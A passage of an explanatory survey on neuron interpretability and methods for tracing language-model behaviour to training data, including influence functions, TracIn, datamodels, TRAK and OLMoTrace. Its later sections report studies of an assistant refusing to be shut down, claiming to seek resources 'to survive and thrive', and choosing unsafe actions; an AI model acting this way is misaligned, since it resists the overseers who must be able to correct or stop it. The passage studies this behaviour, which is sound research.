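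*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by Anthropic Fellows, comes to a similar view by examining what neurons contribute to the output. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, and Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases (the tool is John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

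They also checked whether neurons explain stored facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to that fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers.

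In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, showed that circuits made of neurons could be as small and as faithful as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had not tested neurons fairly because they used the MLP layer's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further and describes many transcoder features as essentially neurons, though it also notes that learned features still score higher on standard interpretability tests.

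### Replies to the case for neurons

Several researchers thought Cammarata had claimed too much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at below 0.01%.

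inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements. Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23, keeping the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

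Goodfire's model looks less sparse when more of its neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the one expert that processes every token untouched. With that expert's neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%, although 12% is enough if the neurons are chosen better. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which groups similar tokens before they reach the neurons. For example, a neuron that receives only legal text will look specialized for it. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, but expected that sorting might matter less there.

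The claim that most neurons have one main job could still be true, and inneratom-ai planned to test it separately. Every neuron could have a clear label even if an answer depended on a few hundred thousand of them. Bushnaq's warning about the scale of the loss also applies to neurons, since even a 2.9% rise in loss may correspond to a lot of training in a model that already predicts well.

An objection about datasets is harder to answer. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted interpretability to predict what models would do in unfamiliar situations, where an explanation that fits ordinary documents may fail. The post proposes testing explanations on gibberish, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

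The "John" neuron shows that a neuron's label can depend heavily on the texts used to study it. A researcher might label it a neuron for password-cracking tools after studying it on articles about computer security, or a neuron for the Gospels after studying it on religious texts. Each label would predict the neuron's activations well within its own collection. Shone and Dunlap cite an earlier finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. The same concern applies to Goodfire's 95%. Telling a passage about the richest 1% from random text is easy, so a better test would include near misses, such as a passage about a battery with 1% of its charge left.

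Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a unit to have one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* separates several criteria that researchers use, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role. The "John" neuron fails the first and arguably passes the other two. Researchers in 2023 judged neurons by the texts that activated them, and researchers in 2026 judged them by what the neurons added to the output, so both could be right about the same neuron.

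Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer and not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons. She argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If she is right, neurons are good units for MLP layers, but researchers still need directions to describe what passes between the layers. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, though much of the evidence from language models dates only from October and November 2026.

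### Units and their training data

Before researchers can ask which data formed a unit, they have to define the unit well enough to measure it. This is simple for a neuron in one trained model, because its activation depends only on the input and the model's weights. It is harder if they retrain the model from different random weights. Two neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the model's output, so a neuron's number in one run can't be used to find its counterpart in the next. Researchers have to look for a counterpart that behaves the same way, much as Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their scores rather than their position.

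A learned feature depends on the autoencoder as well as the model, and the autoencoder has its own training data and random starting point. If researchers retrain the model on different data and then train a new autoencoder, either change could make a feature disappear. They can keep the old autoencoder, but its directions may not fit the new model.

Whether the neuron for cats and cars represents one feature or two affects what the training data can explain about it. If the neuron results from superposition, the network could have paired cats with something else almost equally well. A search of the training data would then turn up photographs of cats and cars, but none that explains why they share a neuron. If the neuron detects a V shape, both kinds of photograph helped to form a single feature. Retraining the network without photographs of cars could help to decide between these accounts.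 A neuron for V shapes should still respond to the front of the first car it is shown, while a neuron that had combined cats and cars through superposition would not be expected to.

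## How is a behaviour traced back to training examples?

The ideal way to test a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it, but repeating this across a large dataset takes too much compute. This test also understates the contribution of examples that have near-copies. The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for near-copies by averaging an example's effect over every possible subset of the other examples. According to *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), computing it exactly takes 2ⁿ training runs for n examples, or more than 10³⁰ runs for only 100 examples.

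Researchers therefore estimate the effect of retraining, usually from gradients. Using gradients requires expressing the behaviour as a number, f, that changes smoothly with the weights. For the assistant that refused to be shut down, f could be the log probability the model gives the refusal. It could also be the loss on a test case or the activation of a single neuron.

### The influence function

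The influence function comes from asking what would happen if one example counted slightly more. Let J(θ) be the average training loss. Koh and Liang give the example z a small extra weight, ε, and consider the weights θ(ε) that minimise

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

With ε = 0, these are the original weights, θ̂. Setting ε = 1/n adds a second copy of z to a dataset of n examples, and ε = −1/n removes z. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

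∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

If ε rises slightly from zero, the second term is no longer zero, and the weights have to move until the first term cancels it. How far they must move depends on how quickly ∇J changes as the weights change. The Hessian, H, contains exactly this information, with one row and one column for each weight. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

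To estimate the effect of removing z, multiply this rate by −1/n. To get from the weights to the behaviour, multiply by the gradient of f:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The factor on the right, ∇L(z, θ̂), is the training example's gradient, which measures how strongly and in which direction the example would push the trained weights. If the model already predicts an example almost perfectly, this gradient is close to zero, and so is the example's influence. Examples with a high loss have larger gradients, so outliers can have a large effect on the model.

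The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts that pull into a movement of the weights. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The pull moves the weights only slightly in directions where a small movement would greatly raise the loss on the rest of the data, and much further in directions where that loss is nearly flat.

Finally, ∇f(θ̂) is the gradient of the behaviour, which measures how much f depends on each weight. The raised T means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added up. An example that moves only weights that f does not depend on has no influence on f. Because this step is a sum over weights, researchers can also split the total by layer or attention head.

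Koh and Liang used a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the Hessian matters. When they left out H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images seem somewhat alike. When they included H⁻¹, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because they looked so unlike the test image that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

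### A worked example

Suppose the model y = wx, which has a single weight, is fitted to the points (1, 1) and (1, 3), with a loss of ½(wx − y)² on each point. The best fit is w = 2, which passes halfway between the points. Without (1, 3), the best fit is w = 1, so the true effect of removing that point is to change w by −1.

For the estimate, let f be w itself, so that its gradient is 1. The Hessian is the average of x², which is also 1. At w = 2, the gradient of the loss on (1, 3) is (2 − 3) × 1 = −1. The formula gives

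½ × 1 × 1 × (−1) = −0.5

which is only half of the true change. The estimate falls short because the Hessian includes the curvature from both points, and one of them is the point being removed. Each point supplies half of the resistance. Once (1, 3) is gone, only half of the resistance remains, and w moves twice as far.

The exact solution for any ε is the curve w = (2 + 3ε)/(1 + ε), and the influence function approximates this curve by its tangent at ε = 0. Removing the point means setting ε = −½, where the tangent gives 1.5 but the exact solution is 1. Adding a second copy means setting ε = ½, where the tangent gives 2.5 but the exact solution is about 2.33. The influence function therefore predicts equal and opposite effects, but removal actually changes w three times as much as addition.

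*Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) derives an exact correction for least squares, which divides the estimate by one minus the point's leverage. Leverage here is the point's share of the total curvature. The point (1, 3) has a leverage of ½, so the corrected estimate is −0.5 / (1 − ½) = −1. If there were a thousand such points, each would have a leverage of 0.001, and the error in the uncorrected estimate would be negligible.

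The average leverage in a linear regression is the number of weights divided by the number of points, so the error matters more when a model has many weights for its data. Leverage also varies between points, so the influence function can rank them in the wrong order. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives an example in which the influence function ranks one point highest, but removing a different point with more leverage changes the prediction most.

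The shortfall also affects groups of examples. Researchers usually estimate a group's influence by adding up the influences of its members. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that this consistently underestimated the effect of removing the group, though the estimates correlated well with the real effects. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes computing each example's influence with the Hessian of the remaining data before adding them up. In the two-point example, using that Hessian gives exactly −1.

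### Why the Hessian is the obstacle

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Large networks usually have many equally good solutions, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have directions with zero or negative curvature, which makes the formula undefined or its result meaningless.

Grosse and colleagues replace H with G + λI. G, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, is calculated by approximating the network's outputs as a linear function of the weights near their trained values, which guarantees that no direction has negative curvature. The damping term, λI, adds a small positive amount to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix always has an inverse. Damping also shrinks the estimates. In the two-point example, λ = 1 would halve the estimate again, to −0.25. With these changes, the formula describes a small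 adjustment to the trained model instead of a complete retraining.

The remaining problem is the size of the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with 52 billion parameters would need about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing the matrix down by approximating H⁻¹v, for a given vector v, through repeated multiplication by H. The same method can find 1/0.5 without division. Starting from 1, repeatedly multiplying by (1 − 0.5) and adding 1 gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. For a network, each repetition takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate result often takes thousands of repetitions.

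An approach that needs less computation came from research on faster training. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, which makes two simplifications. The first is to ignore interactions between layers, leaving a separate block of the matrix for each layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its block still has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. At four bytes each, they would take up more than 1,000 terabytes.

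The second simplification relies on the gradient for a weight being a product, a × g, where a is the activation that enters through the weight and g is the rate at which the loss changes with the total input to the neuron it feeds. For two weights, the entry in the block is the average of a₁a₂g₁g₂ over many inputs. K-FAC replaces it with the average of a₁a₂ multiplied by the average of g₁g₂. It therefore needs only two tables, one for the averages of a₁a₂ and one for the averages of g₁g₂. Each has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, for a total of about 3.4 × 10⁷, or 134 megabytes. A computer can also invert the two tables separately, and has to do so only once for all the behaviours a researcher wants to trace.

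K-FAC's approximation is exact only if activations and gradients vary independently. Suppose that for a single weight, the activation a is 2 and the gradient g is 0 on half of the inputs, while a is 0 and g is 2 on the other half. The weight's gradient, a × g, is always zero, so the curvature should be zero. But a² and g² each average 2, and K-FAC multiplies these averages to get 4.

*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced EK-FAC, which corrects much of this error. EK-FAC uses the two K-FAC tables only to choose a set of directions in the space of weights, then measures the average squared gradient along each direction. For the single weight above, this gives the correct value of zero. This requires storing one more number per weight, another 16.8 million for the layer. EK-FAC let Grosse and colleagues compute influences for their largest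 language model.

Even if the inverse Hessian takes little compute, a researcher still needs the gradient of every candidate training example. The product of ∇f and the inverse Hessian is the same for all training examples, so the researcher computes it once per behaviour and then combines it with each example's gradient. Grosse and colleagues also handled dozens of behaviours in one pass over the data, and for some searches they first narrowed down the candidates with keywords, but they could still search only a fraction of the pretraining text.

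### Adding up the training steps

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the Hessian by examining the training run instead of only the finished model. Their method, TracIn, gives each training example a score equal to the total fall in the test loss over the steps that used it. If every step used a single example, the scores would add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss during training.

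Tracking every step is impractical, so TracIn uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. At each checkpoint it multiplies matching entries of the training example's gradient and the test case's gradient, adds up the results, and multiplies by the step size:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z_test, θₜ)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step on the training example also lowers the loss on the test case, and the score is positive.

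This can give the opposite answer to retraining. In an example with the earlier training points (1, 1) and (1, 3) and the test case (1, 4), training starts at w = 0 and ends at w = 2, with a step size of 0.1 and a checkpoint at each end. At w = 0, both training points raise w, which reduces the test loss, and they score 0.4 and 1.2. At w = 2, (1, 1) lowers w and scores −0.2, while (1, 3) scores 0.2. In total, (1, 1) scores +0.2 and appears helpful. But retraining without it gives w = 3, which lowers the test loss from 2 to 0.5, so by that measure the point was harmful.

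The two results are consistent because (1, 1) helped early in training but held the finished model back. However, its score depends on which checkpoints are used. Each additional checkpoint at w = 2 would subtract another 0.2, so the score would soon become negative. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last checkpoint did. They recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly.

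According to Pruthi and colleagues, TracIn has an advantage over deletion when the data contains many near-copies of a passage, because it can credit every copy for the steps in which the model was still learning the passage. By the end of training, the model may predict the passage so well that the passage's gradient is close to zero, which makes the influence function close to zero too.

### Learning from many retrained models

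Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, returned to retraining, but designed each run to provide information about thousands of examples at once. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They recorded how strongly each classifier favoured the correct class for a given test image, then fitted a linear regression to predict this result from a list of 50,000 ones and zeros showing which images the classifier was trained on.

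Each coefficient in this regression, or datamodel, estimates how much one training image raises or lowers the result for the test image. A penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few examples. The same classifiers can be reused for every test image. They were small enough that one machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 a day. For a large language model, even one such training run would be too expensive.

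The coefficients also showed that many predictions depended on few training images. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, or 0.4% of the data, made the classifiers misclassify the image. Mislabelling 35 training images instead of removing them had the same effect.

A datamodel describes what a training procedure tends to produce, averaged over random starting weights, whereas a circuit is part of one trained network. A datamodel therefore does not explain why a particular network behaves as it does. If two networks trained on the same data solved a task with different circuits, a datamodel could not distinguish between them.

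Many of the same researchers then looked for a way to obtain such scores with less computation. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) first approximates the network's output as a linear function of its weights, near their trained values. In effect, this replaces the network with a much simpler logistic regression model whose inputs are the original network's gradients.

These gradients have as many entries as the network has weights, so TRAK compresses them. Each number in the compressed gradient is a randomly weighted sum of all the original entries. With enough of these numbers, similar gradients remain similar after compression. TRAK can then use a small matrix built from the compressed gradients in place of the Hessian. For logistic regression, the standard estimate of the effect of removing an example includes a correction for leverage like the one in the two-point example. Park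 and colleagues dropped this correction after finding that it made little difference.

Finally, TRAK averages its estimates over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero. On the image and text classifiers that Park and colleagues tested, it was about as effective as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses these steps mathematically. The linear approximation causes substantial errors in the scores but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. The compression is riskier because TRAK may miss the influential examples entirely if it uses too few random sums. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, a condition that many modern networks do not meet.

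### Looking up the text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, without using gradients. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Pang Wei Koh, who helped bring influence functions to deep learning, also worked on the tool.

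The search is fast because OLMoTrace sorts every position in the training data in advance by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary. For each position in the answer, the tool looks up where the rest of the answer would belong in the sorted list. The longest match is at one of the two neighbouring entries, so the tool needs only one search per position.

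OLMoTrace then keeps about one matching passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, preferring long passages with rare words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation. This takes four and a half seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found training documents with the same words.

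Liu and colleagues warn that such a document did not necessarily cause the answer. The model may have learned the fact from pages that word it differently. Word-for-word matching can also miss a source that did matter. For the shutdown refusal, it could find sentences containing "continue existing" but not a novel in which a computer pleads for its life in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so the tool worked well on seven-token snippets but poorly on those longer than 15 tokens.

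### The software in use in 2026

Bergson, an open-source library led by the research group EleutherAI, includes EK-FAC and several newer methods. One of them, MAGIC, treats the entire training run as a single calculation and works backwards through it to find the exact rate at which f would change if an example had counted slightly more during that run. MAGIC therefore needs neither an approximate Hessian nor the assumption that training reached a minimum. SOURCE is a version that takes less computation because it divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each.

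MAGIC still relies on a tangent. In the two-point example, if training had run until w settled at 2, MAGIC would also estimate the effect of removing (1, 3) as −0.5. Its advantage for neural networks is that it computes the right tangent, while EK-FAC only approximates it.

The methods differ both in the question they answer and in what a researcher must have in order to use them:

| Method | Question it answers | What the researcher needs |
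|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | How would this trained model change if the example counted slightly more or less? | The final weights and the training examples |
| TracIn | How much did training on this example lower the loss on the test case along the way? | Checkpoints, step sizes and the training examples |
| MAGIC | How would the result of this run change if the example had counted slightly more or less? | The ability to carry out or exactly repeat the run |
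| Datamodels | How does the result of training depend, on average, on which examples are included? | The training set and enough computing power for many thousands of runs |
| TRAK | The same as for datamodels, but approximately | The training set and a handful of trained models |
| OLMoTrace | Which training documents contain the same words as the answer? | The model's answer and an index of all its training text |

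Quirke and colleagues recommend using the method closest to MAGIC that a project's resources allow, because in their tests such methods agreed better with actual retraining. However, access to checkpoints often limits the choice. The developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release the final weights but not the pretraining checkpoints, so researchers can apply MAGIC and SOURCE to these models only for fine-tuning they do themselves. Influence functions are also more practical for investigating many behaviours, since a researcher can store the training gradients once and reuse them. TrackStar, another method in the library, compresses the gradients first, which makes it the most suitable for very large datasets.

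Bergson can also handle behaviours that have no obvious f, such as giving harmful advice, which can be worded in many ways. The researcher has the model answer a prompt several times, and a second model, the judge, scores how strongly each answer shows the behaviour. The library then constructs an f whose gradient favours the high-scoring answers over the low-scoring ones. The attribution therefore also depends on the judge, and one that scored blunt answers as harmful would lead the search to examples of bluntness.

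*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a newer library that focuses on speed. Like K-FAC, it uses the fact that a layer's gradient is a product of activations and output gradients. For a text of 512 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, storing these two parts separately takes 4.2 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full gradient. For texts of more than 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. The library estimates which form will take less computation for each layer and operation, and uses that one.

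On average, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. That test covered only 512 training sequences, so it doesn't show that an entire pretraining dataset can be searched with little compute. The library can also record gradients during an existing training run without changes to the training code, so developers could collect the information for attribution while they train a model instead of trying to reconstruct it afterwards.

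Another way to reduce the computation is to train a small model to imitate the results. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes gradient similarities for a sample of examples and then trains a small text encoder to reproduce the ranking. The encoder scores new examples 35 times as fast as the gradient calculation on the original model. But it learns from similarities that leave out the inverse Hessian, and it becomes much less accurate on kinds of text missing from its training sample. It is therefore better suited to filtering large amounts of familiar data than to finding an unexpected source.

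## What has tracing to training data found in language models?

Grosse and colleagues compared four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For a given prompt and answer, they looked for the training text that most raised the answer's log probability. For most searches they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. When they used keywords to narrow a search, they scored only 10,000 sequences.

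Many of the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, so the results may not fully apply to that assistant.

### From shared words to shared themes

For the assistant's refusal to be shut down, the smallest model's 20 most influential training sequences all shared a few words with the exchange but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was a news report about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both concerned a wish to go on living or to avoid a final parting, though neither shared much wording with the refusal.

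Other answers followed the same pattern. For the answer to a maths problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, one influential text for the smallest model was a legal document about the clips that hold up a lift, while one for the largest model worked out the average number of friends among four girls. The researchers also took the ten English sequences that most influenced the shutdown refusal and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the exchange. That influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size.

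By this measure, larger models learn more from texts that resemble the answer in meaning. But a reader can easily find a common theme between a refusal to be shut down and many novels. Grosse and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the top sequences for seven prompts. The workers found most of them relevant, but they too read each sequence next to the answer it was supposed to explain. The researchers also set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens. These often looked irrelevant, and it is unclear whether their influence was real or an error. Model size mattered less for simple facts. Even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the fact itself, such as that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation.

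### Copying and word order

A small share of the sequences had much of the influence. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the prompt. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7, and an influence of 0.1 means that it would raise the probability by about 10%. In the largest model, values above 0.1 were rare, so the answers seem to have come from a great many sequences, each with a small effect.

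Grosse and colleagues found no clear case in which an ordinary answer copied a whole sentence from the training text or followed the ideas of a whole paragraph. To check that their method could detect copying, they traced six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address. For these passages, the 100 most influential training sequences all contained nearly identical text. The ordinary answers are therefore unlikely to be direct copies, although the models could have memorised text in subtler ways.

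The researchers were surprised by how much word order mattered. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various made-up training sentences would help a model complete it with the name. Sentences that gave the office before the name had a high influence, even when reworded. A sentence that gave the name first, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", had much less influence. Deleting the office from that sentence didn't change its influence, so the influence came from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. Texts with English followed by Mandarin influenced an English-to-Mandarin translation, but swapping the order typically reduced their influence at least tenfold.

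Grosse and colleagues suggest that this is because a transformer's lower layers process the words it has already read, while its upper layers form the detailed prediction of the next word. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would then change how the lower layers represent the name without making the upper layers more likely to produce it. If so, the models had generalised across wording and even languages, but not from a statement to its reverse. However, a full training run might teach a model both directions in ways that influence functions miss.

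### Which layers and tokens the influence passes through

Because EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, the total influence is a sum of separate contributions from each layer. The gradient of a training sequence is also a sum over its tokens, so the researchers could split the total both ways:

influence ≈ Σ_ℓ Σ_t (∇_ℓ f)ᵀ (G_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ r_ℓ,t

Here ∇_ℓ f is the part of the answer's gradient for layer ℓ, and G_ℓ is that layer's block of the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The last factor, r_ℓ,t, is token t's contribution to that layer's gradient of the training sequence's log probability.

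Averaged over 50 prompts, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly across the lower, middle and upper layers, but individual prompts differed. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, code and translation. For answers in which the assistant played a dangerous AI, it was also mostly in the middle layers, with some above and below.

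The researchers then ranked sequences by their influence through one third of the layers at a time, and found the most abstract generalisation in the middle third. For the sentence about measuring inflation, the top sequences for the lower and upper thirds both contained the words "Consumer Price Index". The top sequence for the middle third did not contain those words, but it discussed the trade deficit, consumer confidence and other economic indicators. In another case, the assistant said that its goal was to acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive". The top sequence for the upper third was about companies that "survive and thrive", while the one for the middle third was an article about a robot that disables its own off switch so it can finish fetching coffee.

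This is a step towards a mechanism, because it indicates where in the network a text affects an answer, but not what the weights there compute, which a circuit would explain. A large contribution from the middle layers means that training on the robot article would change those weights in a way that makes the answer more likely. The analysis also covers only the MLP weights, so it leaves out any learning in the attention heads, such as the formation of induction heads.

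The split by token is also easy to misread. If a sentence about "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the method highlights "President", where the model makes that prediction. Each token's contribution also depends on the words before and after it, so removing the highlighted word wouldn't necessarily have the largest effect.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that scoring individual tokens can reveal evidence that is obscured in a single score for the whole document. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents taught each fact. The useful evidence was in a few tokens, and the rest of the document outweighed it in the overall score. In one example, a document that stated the fact ranked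 only 582nd out of 1,000 by its overall score.

The usual loss is part of the problem, because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct token. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. A model that has learned a fact well may give the crucial token a probability of 0.99, so the loss gradient for that token is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient. When Yu and colleagues used the log-odds instead of the loss, the same document ranked first.

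### Do models look up answers or learn procedures?

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare reasoning with factual recall. For two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics problems, such as computing (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

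For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For a reasoning question, they also counted the answer as found if separate documents together gave every step, such as one with 7 − 4 = 3 and another with 3 × 7 = 21.

| | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | 55% | 7.4% |
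| 35-billion-parameter model | 30% | 0% |

The researchers searched a random part of the 5 million documents and found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

The documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions were often about the method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope, and the smaller model's did for 16. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, despite their different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent among factual questions and among control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers.

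They also acknowledge that the models might instead depend on rare documents outside their sample, since its 2.5 billion tokens were only part of the pretraining data. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the top documents supports their view. The later result on log-odds suggests another explanation. A model that can already subtract will predict the 3 in "7 − 4 = 3" with near certainty, so documents containing that equation may score low even if the model once learned from them. That would explain the missing answers, but not why code for slopes ranked so highly.

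In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced the attribution method TrackStar and used it to search all 160 billion tokens on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model. A keyword search was better at finding passages that state a given fact. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the passages TrackStar found raised the probability of the correct answer more than those found by keyword search. Many of TrackStar's passages did not state the fact. Some just made a common name or a typical kind of answer more likely.

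This could mean that the model partly guesses facts from general patterns. It could also result from testing at the end of training, when a passage that taught the model the fact much earlier may no longer add anything. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text, which suggests that guessing from patterns is more common in weaker models.

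Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to find facts that depended on particular text. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then retrained it without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. If one half was fairly rare, they removed its other mentions too. The first model had learned 261 facts that the second had not. On average, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each of these facts mentioned both halves, while 66% mentioned just one.

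Some of this is probably an artefact of how Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted for the size of each sentence's gradient, because the adjustment favours fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But sentences about one half of a fact are also far more common, and a model can learn from them which answers are likely. Many of the indirect matches for grammar made sense too. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". The study used small models and trained each version only once, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

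Another way to study procedures is to change the training data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from ordinary text, code or mathematics if they first train on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning skills. These sequences contain no facts to memorise, so the benefit must come from something more general. But they are very different from a web page explaining slopes, so the experiments support the broad idea without confirming which documents Ruis and colleagues' models relied on.

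### Do stories about AI make models behave like the AI in them?

Besides the refusal to be shut down, Grosse and colleagues traced two answers in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI. For the largest model, the most influential training sequences were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They concluded that the assistant was probably imitating descriptions of power-seeking AI at an abstract level, not planning for its own survival. They called this weak evidence, because a general ability to plan might come from so many texts that none would rank highly.

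Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested the effect of such texts by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different data. They asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of situations, such as designing its own successor. One set of questions matched situations in synthetic documents that the researchers had added to the training data, and a second set had no matching documents.

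| Pretraining data | Unsafe choices, matching questions | Unsafe choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

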